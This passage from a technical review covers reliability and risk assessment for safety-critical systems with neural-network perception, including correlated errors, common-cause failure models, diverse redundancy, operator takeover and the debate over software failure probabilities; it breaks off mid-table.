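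Păsăreanu and colleagues plot their results, and the early steps can be calculated by hand from their published code. An aircraft that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead has a 0.9 per cent probability of leaving the taxiway within three control steps and a 1.7 per cent probability of exceeding the heading limit. The model's steps have no set duration, so an analyst would have to supply one to convert these probabilities into a rate per hour.

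They also tested a runtime monitor based on rules extracted from the network's internal values. The monitor accepts 82.1 per cent of images, and the network is more accurate on those. If the monitor rejects an image, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. With the monitor, the two probabilities fall to 0.4 and 0.8 per cent.

The analysis assumes that the distribution of images stays fixed and that the test images are independent samples from it. The chain also draws a new error at every step, even if the lighting and the camera position have hardly changed. For the monitor, this gives a probability of ten successive rejections of

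0.179¹⁰ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁸

Păsăreanu and colleagues conclude from the very small probability of aborting that the fail-safe mechanism works well. But the ten images are taken in quick succession from nearly the same place, so one rejection may make the next more likely. If the first image had a 0.179 chance of being rejected and each rejection were followed by another 90 per cent of the time, the probability of aborting would be 0.179 × 0.9⁹, or about 7 per cent.

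Persistent errors could also make the aircraft leave the taxiway more often. Nearly all of the 0.9 per cent comes from one path, in which the aircraft turns right when it should go straight and then twice fails to turn back. A network that estimates every heading as too far left could cause all three mistakes. TaxiNet has a bias in this direction, since it classified 30 per cent of straight headings as pointing left and only 2 per cent as pointing right. If low sun caused this bias and lasted for several steps, multiplying three separate error probabilities would underestimate the probability of leaving the taxiway.

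### Uncertain matrices and changing conditions

A confusion matrix comes from a limited number of images, so its probabilities are uncertain too. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the hazard probabilities, but the software could not analyse more than three control steps within two hours. To reach three steps, they left out every transition that did not appear in the data. For example, they left out the error of placing a far-left aircraft on the right, because the network never made it. With 398 images, the zero-failure bound on the rate of that error is still about 0.75 per cent, even if the images are independent.

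Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, modelled a car that brakes automatically when the object detector YOLO11 recognises a stationary car ahead. They divided the distance between the cars into short segments and calculated a confidence interval for the detection probability in each, rather than using a single value. They widened these intervals because the detection probability also varies within a segment, then used them to calculate the lowest and highest probabilities of a safe stop.

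To test the result, they ran the braking system 500 times in a driving simulator, with the car starting 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of the runs. Their range contained the true probability of a safe stop for every interval length they tried, while a method that used single estimates, from a 2023 paper by Badithela and colleagues, did not capture it for any of them.

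This is good evidence against ignoring uncertainty in the matrix, but not much evidence about correlated errors. The detection probability in the model depends on the current distance and not on whether the detector missed the car in the previous frame. The data were 181,000 images from 500 approaches to the same red Toyota, or about nine images per approach for every five metres. Treating these images as independent makes the confidence intervals too narrow. The method's additional widening was not designed to compensate for this, but it may have done so in the simulator.

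The recent work closest to a model of correlated errors is *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), which builds a separate confusion matrix and Markov chain for each environmental condition. This accounts for causes of error that last through a whole demand, such as darkness. The analyst then weights the hazard probabilities by how often each condition occurs, as in the earlier sums over contexts.

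The result can differ greatly from that of a single matrix. Suppose a detector misses 90 per cent of frames in fog and 0.1 per cent in clear weather, and 1 per cent of approaches are in fog. It misses 1 per cent of frames overall, as in the first example. The probability of ten misses in a row is 0.01 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.0035, plus a negligible amount for clear weather. This is close to the result for persistent errors, even though the misses are independent within each condition.

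Separate matrices do not cover every shared cause of errors. For example, an obstacle may have an unusual shape that the detector misses in every frame, even in clear weather. In all of these models, a miss on one frame does not raise the probability of a miss on the next in the same state and condition. An analyst could add this dependence by including the previous error in the state of the Markov chain. The analyst would then have to estimate the probabilities from recorded sequences, because shuffling the images destroys the information about which errors follow one another. The amount of useful data also depends on the number of separate runs of errors. A recording with 100 missed frames in ten runs provides only ten examples of how a run begins and ends.

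### What dynamic models add to fault trees

A static fault tree represents each basic event as something that has either happened or not. It has no natural way to distinguish ten consecutive misses from ten scattered over an hour, or a valve that closes in time from one that closes too late. It also handles circular dependence poorly. A wrong estimate changes the valve command, which changes the level, which changes the next image and the chance of another wrong estimate. To draw this loop in a fault tree, the analyst would have to place an event beneath itself or copy it for every time step.

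Markov models can represent the order of events, repair and feedback. Their main limitation is size, since twenty components that can each be working or failed already give more than a million combinations. Simulation avoids listing them all and can include fixed inspection dates or continuous physical processes, but rare hazards require many runs. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), for example, examines perception failures in different braking states and the effect of late detections. Accidents were clearly more probable when the probability of a perception failure was 10⁻³ rather than 10⁻⁴.

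The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission examined these methods for digital control systems between 2007 and 2009. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, PSAM 18, 2026) summarises three of the Commission's studies. One used a digital feedwater control system, which regulates the supply of water that a plant turns into steam. It found that Markov models combined with failure mode and effects analysis could represent some of the system's behaviour, but that the size of the models, the transition probabilities and the lack of data on software failures were obstacles. Another concluded that dynamic methods may be necessary when the timing or order of digital failures affects how an accident develops.

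Liu and colleagues attribute 19 unexpected reactor trips from 2016 to 2023, about 5.6 per cent of the total, to digital control failures, and list feedwater control among the systems most often involved. But the event records do not consistently include operating hours, demands or the number of installed devices, so an analyst can use them to decide which failures belong in a model, but not to calculate most of its transition rates.

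### A simulation built from STPA results

*Finite-state automata modeling pattern of systems-theoretic process analysis results* (Zikrullah, 2021) shows how to turn STPA findings into a dynamic model. The example system compresses natural gas on the seabed and has no learned component. The unsafe control action is failing to shut down the compressor when the gas is very hot. In the simulation, the gas gets this hot once a year on average.

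Each loss scenario becomes an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. A hardware component can be working, failed without anyone knowing, or under repair, and technicians inspect it every six months. A software fault enters at a random time and stays hidden until a demand reveals it. The unsafe control action occurs when the gas becomes too hot while one of the automata is in a failed state. Zikrullah simulated ten years of operation 500,000 times.

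| Cause | Failures per hour | Unsafe control actions per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logic solver (the safety computer), hidden and detected failures | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻³ |
| Actuator, hidden failures | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Sensor, hidden failures | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Software fault | 1 × 10⁻⁸ (assumed) | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Sensor, detected failures | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
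| Communication equipment | 1 × 10⁻⁸ (assumed) | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The total is about 3.5 × 10⁻³ per year, or one unsafe action every 290 years. The static formula for hidden failures, with the software fault added, gives 4.0 × 10⁻³. The simulation changes the result little because nothing in this example feeds back; for instance, the gas temperature does not affect how often the sensor fails.

The software failure rate affects the result much more than the choice of method does. Zikrullah marks the rate as an assumption that needs discussion, and a second parameter table uses 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 500 times the first value. At that higher rate, with the other rates unchanged, software would cause roughly 0.04 unsafe actions per year, about 12 times as many as all the hardware together. Zikrullah's model also gave a result 76 times higher at that rate than Juntao Zhang and colleagues' 2019 model did.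 Zikrullah attributes the difference to parameters and connections missing from the description of the older model.

The simulated total omits some of the STPA findings, including a flaw in the shutdown algorithm and a conflict over shared computing resources. Zikrullah considers that engineers can remove such one-off faults by redesign and that the model cannot represent them. The same exclusion would leave out the main concern with a learned component, which usually has weak spots that nobody can fully remove. An automaton for the tank's network would need separate states for conditions such as the presence or absence of foam, each with its own probability of a wrong reading.

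### Returning the result to the event sequence

The analyst can use a dynamic model for the loop alone and keep the fault tree for the rest of the system. For each condition, the analyst uses the model to calculate the probability that the loop fails during one demand, then multiplies it by the frequency of demands in that condition. Adding the results across conditions, as before, gives the frequency of loop failure.

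Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tank's network returns one reading per second. In foam, a spell of low readings begins once in 10,000 readings, and each low reading is followed by another 98 per cent of the time. An overflow needs a spell of at least 150 seconds. A half-hour filling contains 1,800 readings, so the probability is approximately

1,800 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.009

About 0.5 per cent of the readings in foam are wrong. If the errors were independent, the probability that 150 given readings were all wrong would be about 10⁻³⁴⁵.

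With two fillings an hour and foam in one of every 2,000, the loop fails about 9 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. The analyst uses this as the initiating event frequency and multiplies it by the probability that the float switch fails in foam.

The two models must be consistent. The dynamic model must start from the conditions that earlier events have created. If the sequence begins with a high tank level, a simulation that starts with the tank half empty gives the network too much time to recover. The analyst must also count each safeguard only once. If the simulation already includes the runtime monitor, the analyst must not reduce the result again in the fault tree for the errors the monitor catches.

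### Choosing the length of a demand

A demand should last long enough for the process to return to normal and for the cause of an error to disappear before the next demand starts. The cause usually takes longer to disappear. In the first example, where misses persist 90 per cent of the time, the correlation between two frames falls below 0.01 when they are about 43 frames apart. Even at that distance, the detector is twice as likely as usual to miss the later frame if it missed the earlier one. The probability comes within 10 per cent of its normal value only after about 65 frames, or 6.5 seconds at ten frames per second.

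For rare failures, analysts should therefore compare the probability of a failure just after another failure with the overall probability of failure. A small correlation coefficient is not enough to show that the failures are independent. If there are too few recorded failures of the whole loop for this comparison, analysts can use milder events, such as low readings that last at least ten seconds.

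A natural unit of operation, such as one filling of the tank, one approach to a sign or one landing, is often a good first choice for the demand. Errors in separate units may still share a cause. For example, foam from a contaminated delivery of liquid can affect every filling for a day. The analyst can then use a whole day as the demand, or keep the filling as the demand and calculate separately for contaminated and clean deliveries. The second choice preserves more detail, but the tests must cover enough separate deliveries, since 48 fillings from one contaminated delivery are not 48 independent tests.

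The zero-failure bound on the hourly rate depends only on the operating time, so defining a demand as a longer period does not weaken it. But if each demand is a day long, several overflows on the same day count as one failure. That is appropriate if the first overflow shuts the plant down. If the plant keeps running, the analyst also has to estimate how many overflows occur on a day that has at least one.

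## Redundant channels, backup protection and shared causes of failure

If a learned component fails too often, engineers can add a second channel that does the same job, or a backup that brings the process to a safe state. Either can lower the calculated failure frequency a thousandfold, but a cause that disables both the component and the added protection can remove most of that reduction.

### The beta-factor model

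The beta-factor model, which Bao, Shorthill and colleagues (2022), in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, describe as one of the oldest models of common-cause failure, splits a component's failure probability Q into two parts:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

The first part covers failures of that component alone. The second covers failures that hit all the redundant components together, and β is their share of the total. If one working channel out of two is enough, then

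P(both fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

If two networks each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail on one demand in a million. If they share a tenth of their failures, the probability that both fail on a given demand rises to 10⁻⁴ + 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 10,000.

| Networks, each failing once in 1,000 demands | β = 0 | β = 1% | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
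| Two | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three | 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

With β at 10 per cent, adding a second network reduces the failure probability tenfold, but adding a third hardly reduces it further. But if the controller closes the tank's inlet whenever either of two networks reads high, false high readings will stop production up to twice as often as with one network.

For rare failures, β is roughly the probability that the second network fails on a demand on which the first has failed. Engineers can measure this, but to support a β of at most 1 per cent, the zero-failure bound requires about 300 independent failures of the first network, none of which the second shares. If the first network fails once in 1,000 demands, collecting that many failures takes about 300,000 demands.

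### RESHA

An analyst can apply the model only after finding out which components might fail together. Ordinary STPA tends to hide this, because analysts draw one controller for each function and consider its redundant copies only when they look for causes. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control*, developed RESHA, short for redundancy-guided systems-theoretic hazard analysis, to bring the copies in from the start. It has seven steps:

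1. The analyst draws the system with all its redundant divisions, the units within them and the modules within the units.
2. The analyst builds a fault tree from hardware failures alone, including those that identical parts could share.
3. The analyst draws an STPA control structure for each layer of redundancy and lists the unsafe control actions.
4. Each unsafe control action that could cause the top event enters the fault tree as a software failure, next to the hardware failure of the same module.
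5. The analyst looks for the same unsafe control action in several copies of a module. If the copies run the same software, the analyst adds a basic event for all of them failing together.
6. The analyst calculates the minimal cut sets and looks for those with the fewest events, especially single events that are enough to cause the top event.
7. The analyst uses STPA's general causes to work out what could trigger these events and how to prevent them.

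Shorthill and colleagues applied RESHA to a digital reactor trip system with four identical divisions. In each division, bistable processors decide whether the plant measurements call for a shutdown. Logic processors combine their signals, and output modules and selective processors pass the command on to the breakers. A separate diverse protection system and operators in the main control room or a reserve room can also shut the reactor down. The top event is a failure to shut the reactor down when conditions require it.

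The analysis identified 196 unsafe control actions. It assumed no software diversity within the system and included shared failures only within one division or across all four.

| Part of the system | Fewest basic events that defeat it | Cut sets of that size |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trip system | 4 | 468 |
| Automatic functions only | 2 | 52 |
| Main protection system only | 1 | 13 |

All 13 single events in the last row are common-cause failures, five in hardware and eight in software. The software failures come from four types of module, each of which can fail to send its command or send it too late in every division at once. Having four divisions therefore gives no protection against a fault in the software that they all run.

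The list of 13 does not include a shared sensor failure, although Shorthill and colleagues describe one in the last step, where a false steam generator pressure reading keeps all the bistable processors from acting in time. The tree has one sensor event per division, so an analyst using it to estimate a frequency would have to add an event for sensors that fail together.

### Numbers for the trip system

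Zhang and colleagues put probabilities into the tree. For the software of a bistable processor, they used BAHAMAS and a beta-factor calculation:

| Software failure | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| One processor alone | 1.554 × 10⁻⁴ | 83% |
| All bistable processors in one division | 2.320 × 10⁻⁵ | 12% |
| All bistable processors in all four divisions | 8.494 × 10⁻⁶ | 5% |

If the failures were independent, the probability that one given processor in each of the four divisions failed would be about 10⁻¹⁵. The shared failure is nearly ten billion times more likely. It is also almost seven times as likely as failure of the whole trip system (1.270 × 10⁻⁶), because a software failure makes the whole system fail only if the diverse protection system and the operators also fail.

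In Zhang and colleagues' plant model, the older analogue trip system has a failure probability of 4.288 × 10⁻⁶. They describe the digital system's failure probability as about half of this, but it is 30 per cent of it. With the digital system, the calculated frequency of core damage after general plant disturbances falls from 1.073 × 10⁻⁶ to 6.418 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year.

A 5 per cent share for failures across all divisions looks low for identical software. If every software failure affected all four divisions, the probability of a shared failure would be 22 times higher. Bao and colleagues later adopted a scoring table that allows a much larger β. Engineers score eight subjects, including software diversity, similarity of inputs, testing and safety culture, and add up the points. The hardware version of the table gives a β between 0.001 and 0.3, and the software version gives one between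 0.001 and 0.999.

But adding points is a poor way to estimate β for software. Two channels that run the same program on the same inputs will fail together every time, so their β is 1. Yet the table gives 0.48 if the team scores perfectly on the other six subjects. Bao and colleagues rejected multiplying the scores because one good score could then make β far too small. Their additive method has a milder form of the same problem, since good management can offset a complete lack of diversity.

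### Failures shared between systems

A plant's backup systems may also share software with each other. In their 2024 report, Shorthill and colleagues extended the method to failures shared by the reactor trip system and the system that starts safety equipment such as emergency core cooling. In an earlier study, processors for both functions were in the same rack.

They look for groups of components linked by coupling factors, which are the conditions that let one cause reach several components. They use three categories: common input, common software design and common functional requirements. With Nᵢ coupling factors in category i, the number of possible groups is

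number of groups = (2^N₁ − 1) × (2^N₂ − 1) × (2^N₃ − 1)

One common input, two functions and two software designs give 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 groups. A trip processor that runs the first design belongs to four of them, so it needs five basic events, one for failing alone and four for failing with others. Shorthill and colleagues expect experts to screen out unlikely groups and leave the groups' probabilities to future work.

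They also used RESHA to analyze an early reactor safety design by GE-Hitachi. They found two shared software failures in the voting devices, whereas the company's own fault tree had one.

### Coupling factors of learned components

The three categories still apply to learned components, but an analyst has to interpret them more broadly. For example, two networks trained on the same labels have a common functional requirement. The table shows how two level-reading networks on the tank could fail together.

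| Coupling factor | Shared failure | Possible separation |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Neither network has seen foam | Images from different plants and teams |
| Labels | Both learn the same 20-centimetre error | Labels from a different instrument |
| Architecture | Both shrink the image until thin foam disappears | Conventional image processing in one channel |
| Sensor | Condensation on one camera blurs both inputs | Two cameras in separate housings |
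| Hard inputs | Foam hides the liquid from any camera | A measurement that foam does not disturb |

If the analyst treats training data as a separate category and the networks use two data sets, the nine groups above become 27. Each group needs a probability, so it is better to start with the factors the components share than to list every combination.

Hard inputs matter even if the developers share nothing. Let θ(x) be the probability that a network from a given development process fails on input x. For two networks developed separately by that process,

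P(both fail) = sum of P(x) × θ(x)² over all x

If two channels have the same probability of failing on any given input, and fail independently on it, the probability that both fail is larger than the square of their average failure probability unless all inputs are equally hard. In the fog example from the first section, a network misses one obstacle in 100 in fog and one in 100,000 in clear weather, and fog accounts for 1 per cent of demands. Two such networks, independent within each kind of weather, miss the same obstacle about once in a million demands. Multiplying their overall failure probabilities would give 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, about 80 times too low. Multiplying within each condition, then weighting by how often the condition occurs, avoids this error if the conditions account for what makes inputs hard.

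### Evidence on diversity

In 1986 Knight and Leveson published an experiment on programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Shorthill and colleagues cite a 1990 case in which four mathematics programs from different companies, written in different languages, produced the same wrong results.

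Separately trained models may have more in common than separately trained programmers do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites a comparison of many pairs of models in which errors became more correlated as the models became more capable. The comparison concerns generative models, and its result may not apply to a network that reads a sight glass. If it does, better training will help a redundant system less than it helps a single network. For example, if training cuts each network's failure probability from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ but raises β from 10 to 30 per cent, the probability of a shared failure falls from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of about three instead of ten.

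*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) proposes two measures for detectors that examine the same scene. Coverage is the share of detections that at least one detector gets right, and certainty is the share that all of them get right. If two detectors both find a person, only one finds a bicycle and neither finds a dog, coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. No voting rule can recover an object that every detector misses, so coverage is the upper limit on what redundancy can achieve.

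For two detectors with similar error rates, an analyst can obtain a rough β from these measures:

β ≈ 2 × (1 − coverage) / (2 − coverage − certainty)

Suppose coverage is 98 per cent and certainty is 90 per cent. Both detectors are then wrong on 2 per cent of detections, and at least one is wrong on 10 per cent. Their average error rate is therefore 6 per cent, and β is one third. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.36 per cent of detections. For a fault tree, the analyst should repeat the calculation using only missed objects, because coverage and certainty also count false detections, which usually lead to a different hazard.

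Nagao and Machida compared combinations of two and three detectors on images from a driving simulator, varying the detection model or the camera. They recommend high coverage with fairly low certainty, because detectors that always agree add little to one another. This recommendation needs more caution in a control loop, because lower certainty at the same coverage means more disagreements, and each disagreement that the system resolves by stopping is another demand on the fallback.

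*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures the benefit of voting among programs written by language models. Its "redundancy effectiveness" is the gain from majority voting divided by the gain expected if the programs failed independently. If three programs each pass 90 per cent of tests and their failures are independent, the majority vote would pass 97.2 per cent. A measured rate of 93 per cent would mean an effectiveness of 42 per cent.

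Engineers can also vary the inputs. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) describes systems that use different models and give them different images. Different images can help when a lens is dirty, but not when an obstacle looks like the background from every angle. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) offers only a starting point for measuring correlated failures. None of this work supplies a general β for pairs of networks, so analysts have to estimate β by testing the particular pair in its conditions of use.

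### Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) calculates a hazard rate for a redundant system with learned components. The system detects obstacles for unstaffed freight trains that run at up to 120 kilometres per hour. The hazard is that the system reports "no obstacle" when one is present. The target is at most 10⁻⁷ such failures per hour, the limit for safety integrity level 3.

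Each detection module has two channels with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one, and also signals a fault if the channels disagree for long. The complete system has three such modules, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track.

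Gleirscher and colleagues start from a fault tree for one module and convert it into a Markov model. From published error rates, they conclude that neither kind of channel currently misses fewer than 2 per cent of obstacles, and they use 4 per cent in their calculation. They assume two obstacles or episodes of degraded images per day:

one module: 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 per demand

three modules: 2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

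The result is about 290 times better than the target. For one module, the paper gives a hazard rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but its inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. This error does not affect the final figure, which the paper calculates from the probability per demand.

The final figure is in effect 0.04 to the sixth power, so it holds only if the six channels miss obstacles independently. The design can tolerate some dependence within a module. If the two channels of each module share a tenth of their misses, a module fails on 0.5 per cent of demands and the system's hazard rate rises to 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, still within the target. Dependence between modules has a much larger effect. If all three modules share a tenth of their failures, the rate is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 130 times the target. The system meets the target only if the modules share at most about one failure in 1,300.

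Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether a module's two channels are independent. An algorithm marks the pixels essential to each channel's output, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of marks are related. If they are, engineers retrain the network or change its structure. The paper reports no results from this test.

The test also compares the pixels that the channels rely on, but the multiplication requires their misses to be independent. Engineers can check that only by comparing the misses themselves. Two channels that both recognise a fallen tree should rely on many of the same pixels, so good channels may fail the test. Channels that rely on different pixels may still both miss a dark object at night. To show directly that the three modules meet the target, engineers would need about 2.5 million independent obstacles without a joint miss. At two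 obstacles a day, one train would take around 3,400 years to encounter that many.

Bad weather can blind all the cameras at once. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that at least one channel of a module will recognise dense fog or snow and trigger an emergency stop. That is plausible when the image is blank, but light fog may hide a distant obstacle while the image still looks normal.

They acknowledge that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, so they propose certification under ANSI/UL 4600 instead. Their study derives a frequency per hour from a fault tree that includes a learned component, which the rover analysis described earlier does not do. Their study does not begin with an STPA, and its error rates do not come from tests of the proposed channels.

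### Conventional trips as backups

A conventional trip, such as the tank's float switch, is a simple protective function that forces the process into a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. It is often a better second channel than another network, because it shares no training data or labels with the first channel and there are failure records for its parts.

As with any safeguard in an event sequence, the analyst needs the probability that the trip fails given that the loop has failed, not the trip's average failure probability. Suppose frost is present during 1 per cent of fillings, and the switch fails on half of demands in frost but only one in 200 in other weather. Its average failure probability is about 1 per cent. But frost also covers the camera's window, and nine in ten of the network's failures occur in frost, so when the loop fails, the switch also fails about 45 per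 cent of the time. Routine tests in mild weather would not reveal this higher probability.

A learned controller can also create demands that the trip cannot meet. Suppose the switch operates at 3.5 metres and its valve takes 20 seconds to close. If the level rises at one centimetre per second, the liquid needs 50 seconds to reach the rim at 4 metres, so the valve closes in time. If the controller has learned to open a second inlet and the level rises three times as fast, the liquid reaches the rim in about 17 seconds and the tank overflows, even though every part of the trip works. Engineers have to check the trip against the fastest change that the controller's actuators can produce, not the fastest that the old controller produced.

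### Human takeover

Operators can notice problems that no designer foresaw, but their success depends on what the automation has just done. In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) argue that reactors can move to high levels of automation only if the risk of transferring control between AI and humans is acceptable. They used STPA to find unsafe actions during the transfer. The AI's request for help may come too late or not at all. The operator may fail to respond, take over without understanding the state of the plant, or leave the transfer incomplete.

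They cite a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One, a US power plant, in which the transfer of control-rod control from automatic to manual was incomplete and reactor power rose too high within about 40 seconds. They list too much trust in the automation, too little practice, distraction and poor displays among the causes of a failed takeover. Several of these become more likely as the automation improves, because operators who rarely need to intervene get less practice and have more reason to trust it.

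Mascherona and colleagues' analysis is qualitative. An analyst who wants a probability should not simply use a standard value for operator error, such as the one in 1,000 used for the ship's crew in the scrubber study. That crew responds to an alarm, but a learned component may fail without raising one.

Suppose a runtime monitor detects nine in ten dangerous errors and alerts the operator, who then fails to take over once in 100 times. Without an alert, the operator misses nine in ten errors. The probability that nobody corrects an error is

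0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.099

An analyst who treated the monitor and the operator as independent safeguards would multiply 0.1 by 0.01 and get 0.001, which is about 100 times too low. More training in responding to alerts would barely change the true figure, since over 90 per cent of it comes from errors that trigger no alert. A separate gauge would help more, if the operator checks it. If the control-room display shows only the network's estimate of the level, the operator sees the same false value as the controller and has no reason to intervene.

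## Working without a defensible failure probability

The methods described so far all require a failure probability for the learned component, and often nobody can defend one. The network may be new, its developers may retrain it every month, or the share of failures common to two networks may be a guess. Some safety engineers conclude that analysts should not assign probabilities to software at all. Others keep the calculation but solve it for the reliability the component would need, or replace the estimate with a cautious bound.

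### The dispute over software probabilities

In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), Leveson argues that nobody can predict likelihood accurately. Failure records describe older systems, and engineers usually build a new system because the old ones are no longer good enough. Even if the design stays the same, its use and surroundings change, and in her view systems drift towards higher risk.

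Leveson mainly criticizes the risk matrix, a table in which teams rate each event by severity and likelihood. She compares official ratings with STPA results from two military projects. The official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, because the hardware was redundant and the software was developed rigorously. Leveson objects that redundant copies of a program share its design errors, and that rigorous development does not help if the requirements are wrong. She attributes almost all accidents involving software to flawed requirements. The STPA found realistic ways for each "improbable" failure to occur. In the second project, a naval vessel entered service on the basis of its official assessment, and the STPA was ignored. Within two months the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine in a way that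 resembled one of the STPA scenarios.

Leveson calls this evidence anecdotal. It shows that teams underestimate likelihood when they leave out causes or rate failures one at a time, but a fault tree that included those causes and combinations of failures might have produced better estimates. She doubts this because fault trees need a detailed design and, in her view, omit many causes that are not component failures.

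She proposes rating the strength of the available controls instead of likelihood. Causes that engineers can eliminate by design rank best, followed by those they can reduce by design, those they can only detect and mitigate, and those they can address only with training and procedures. For a NASA study of crewed space missions, her group combined severity with ratings of how effectively and how easily engineers could mitigate each hazard, then ranked hundreds of possible designs by a weighted average.

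This ranking still depends on likelihood, since a strong control is valuable because it makes the hazard rarer. Leveson acknowledges that assumption. Choices between designs also imply a likelihood. Suppose a second trip costs €200,000 over a plant's 20-year life and would prevent nine in ten spills, each of which costs €10 million. An owner who rejects the trip as too expensive is assuming that spills occur less often than about once in 900 years without it, and others can challenge that figure if it is written down.

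Littlewood and Strigini (2022) make a similar point in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*. Daniels and Tudor, who also criticize software statistics, had argued that nearly 30 years of service show aviation's software standard, DO-178, to be sufficient. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is itself a statistical argument, but a vague one. To complete it, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most certified systems achieved the required reliability, and that they did so because they followed the standard. They could then estimate the chance that the next aircraft type will also achieve that reliability.

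Both sides agree that nobody can demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour before a system enters service. But many targets are less demanding. The software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed a failure probability of up to 10⁻³ per demand, partly because a hard-wired system backed it up. Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually demonstrated with high confidence that the software-based system met this target.

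The critics also claimed that the usual model of independent demands with a constant failure probability is flawed. Ladkin (2022) replies in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that their examples break the model's conditions. One example is a program whose behaviour depends on the date, and Littlewood and Strigini call it a textbook mistake to test such a program without a proper sample of dates. Software faults are systematic, but probabilities can still describe the failures they cause. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* explains that this is because nobody knows when an input that triggers a fault will next arrive.

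### Both positions applied to a learned component

Leveson's objection to relying on past data is stronger for learned components than for ordinary software, since retraining can change the response to any input and the inputs can drift. Her objection to relying on rigorous development also applies, because a team can follow every step of its training procedure and still have no images of foam in the training data.

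Leveson's ranking of controls works less well. In the tank example, engineers can reduce misreadings by adding images of foam to the training data, which ranks second. A float switch that detects a high level and closes the inlet ranks third. The ranking therefore places retraining above the switch, although the switch has a known failure rate and nobody knows without testing whether retraining halved the misreadings or cut them a thousandfold. Leveson concedes that the ranking may be too simple and suggests estimating how well each control works, which is already close to estimating a probability.

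Littlewood and Strigini's position also has limits. They consider independent demands plausible for reactor protection, where demands may be a year apart, but independence is less plausible for successive camera images. The bound that the evidence supports may also be too weak, as when it is 10⁻³ per demand and the design requires 10⁻⁶.

A National Academies committee on digital systems in nuclear plants noted that software engineers disagree about whether anyone can assess an accurate failure probability. The committee still agreed that analysts can use such a probability to find the relative influence of digital failures, and that this is better than ignoring them. But importance measures show that a component's apparent influence can depend on the probability assigned to it.

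### Calculating backwards

An analyst who cannot estimate the probability p of an unsafe control action can still calculate the system's failure frequency at the two extremes. Let f₀ be the frequency if the action never occurs, and f₁ the frequency if it occurs every time its context arises. Then

f(p) = f₀ + p × (f₁ − f₀)

and the largest acceptable probability is

allowed p = (target − f₀) / (f₁ − f₀)

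In the example from the section on fault trees, the ship's scrubber fails to clean the exhaust 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, and the crew ignores one alarm in 1,000. Suppose a network replaces the emissions sensor and the owner accepts 10⁻⁶ breaches per hour. There would be 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ breaches per hour with no alarm and 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ with a perfect one, all due to the crew ignoring it. To stay within the owner's limit, the network may miss at most 1.7 per cent of scrubber failures.

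Engineers can test the resulting requirement. By the zero-failure bound, the network passes if it reports about 180 independent scrubber failures without a miss. A single ship would take around 360 years to produce that many failures, so engineers would have to stage them. If the target were below 5.6 × 10⁻⁸, even a perfect network would not meet it, and the owner would have to improve the crew's response or the scrubber itself.

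Setting a basic event to "certain" in a fault tree leaves all the other events at their average probabilities. If the network tends to fail in conditions that also impair the crew or a backup, f₁ calculated this way is too low and the requirement is too lenient.

**Importance measures** summarise the same comparison. If f is the current frequency, the two measures from the scrubber study are f₁ − f₀ (Birnbaum) and (f − f₀)/f (Fussell–Vesely). Two others are ratios:

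risk achievement worth = f₁ / f

risk reduction worth = f / f₀

The first is how many times more often the system would fail if the event always occurred. The second is how many times less often it would fail if the event never occurred. This table compares three events in the scrubber's fault tree, with an invented probability for the network:

| Event | Assumed probability | Birnbaum (per hour) | Risk achievement worth | Risk reduction worth | Fussell–Vesely |
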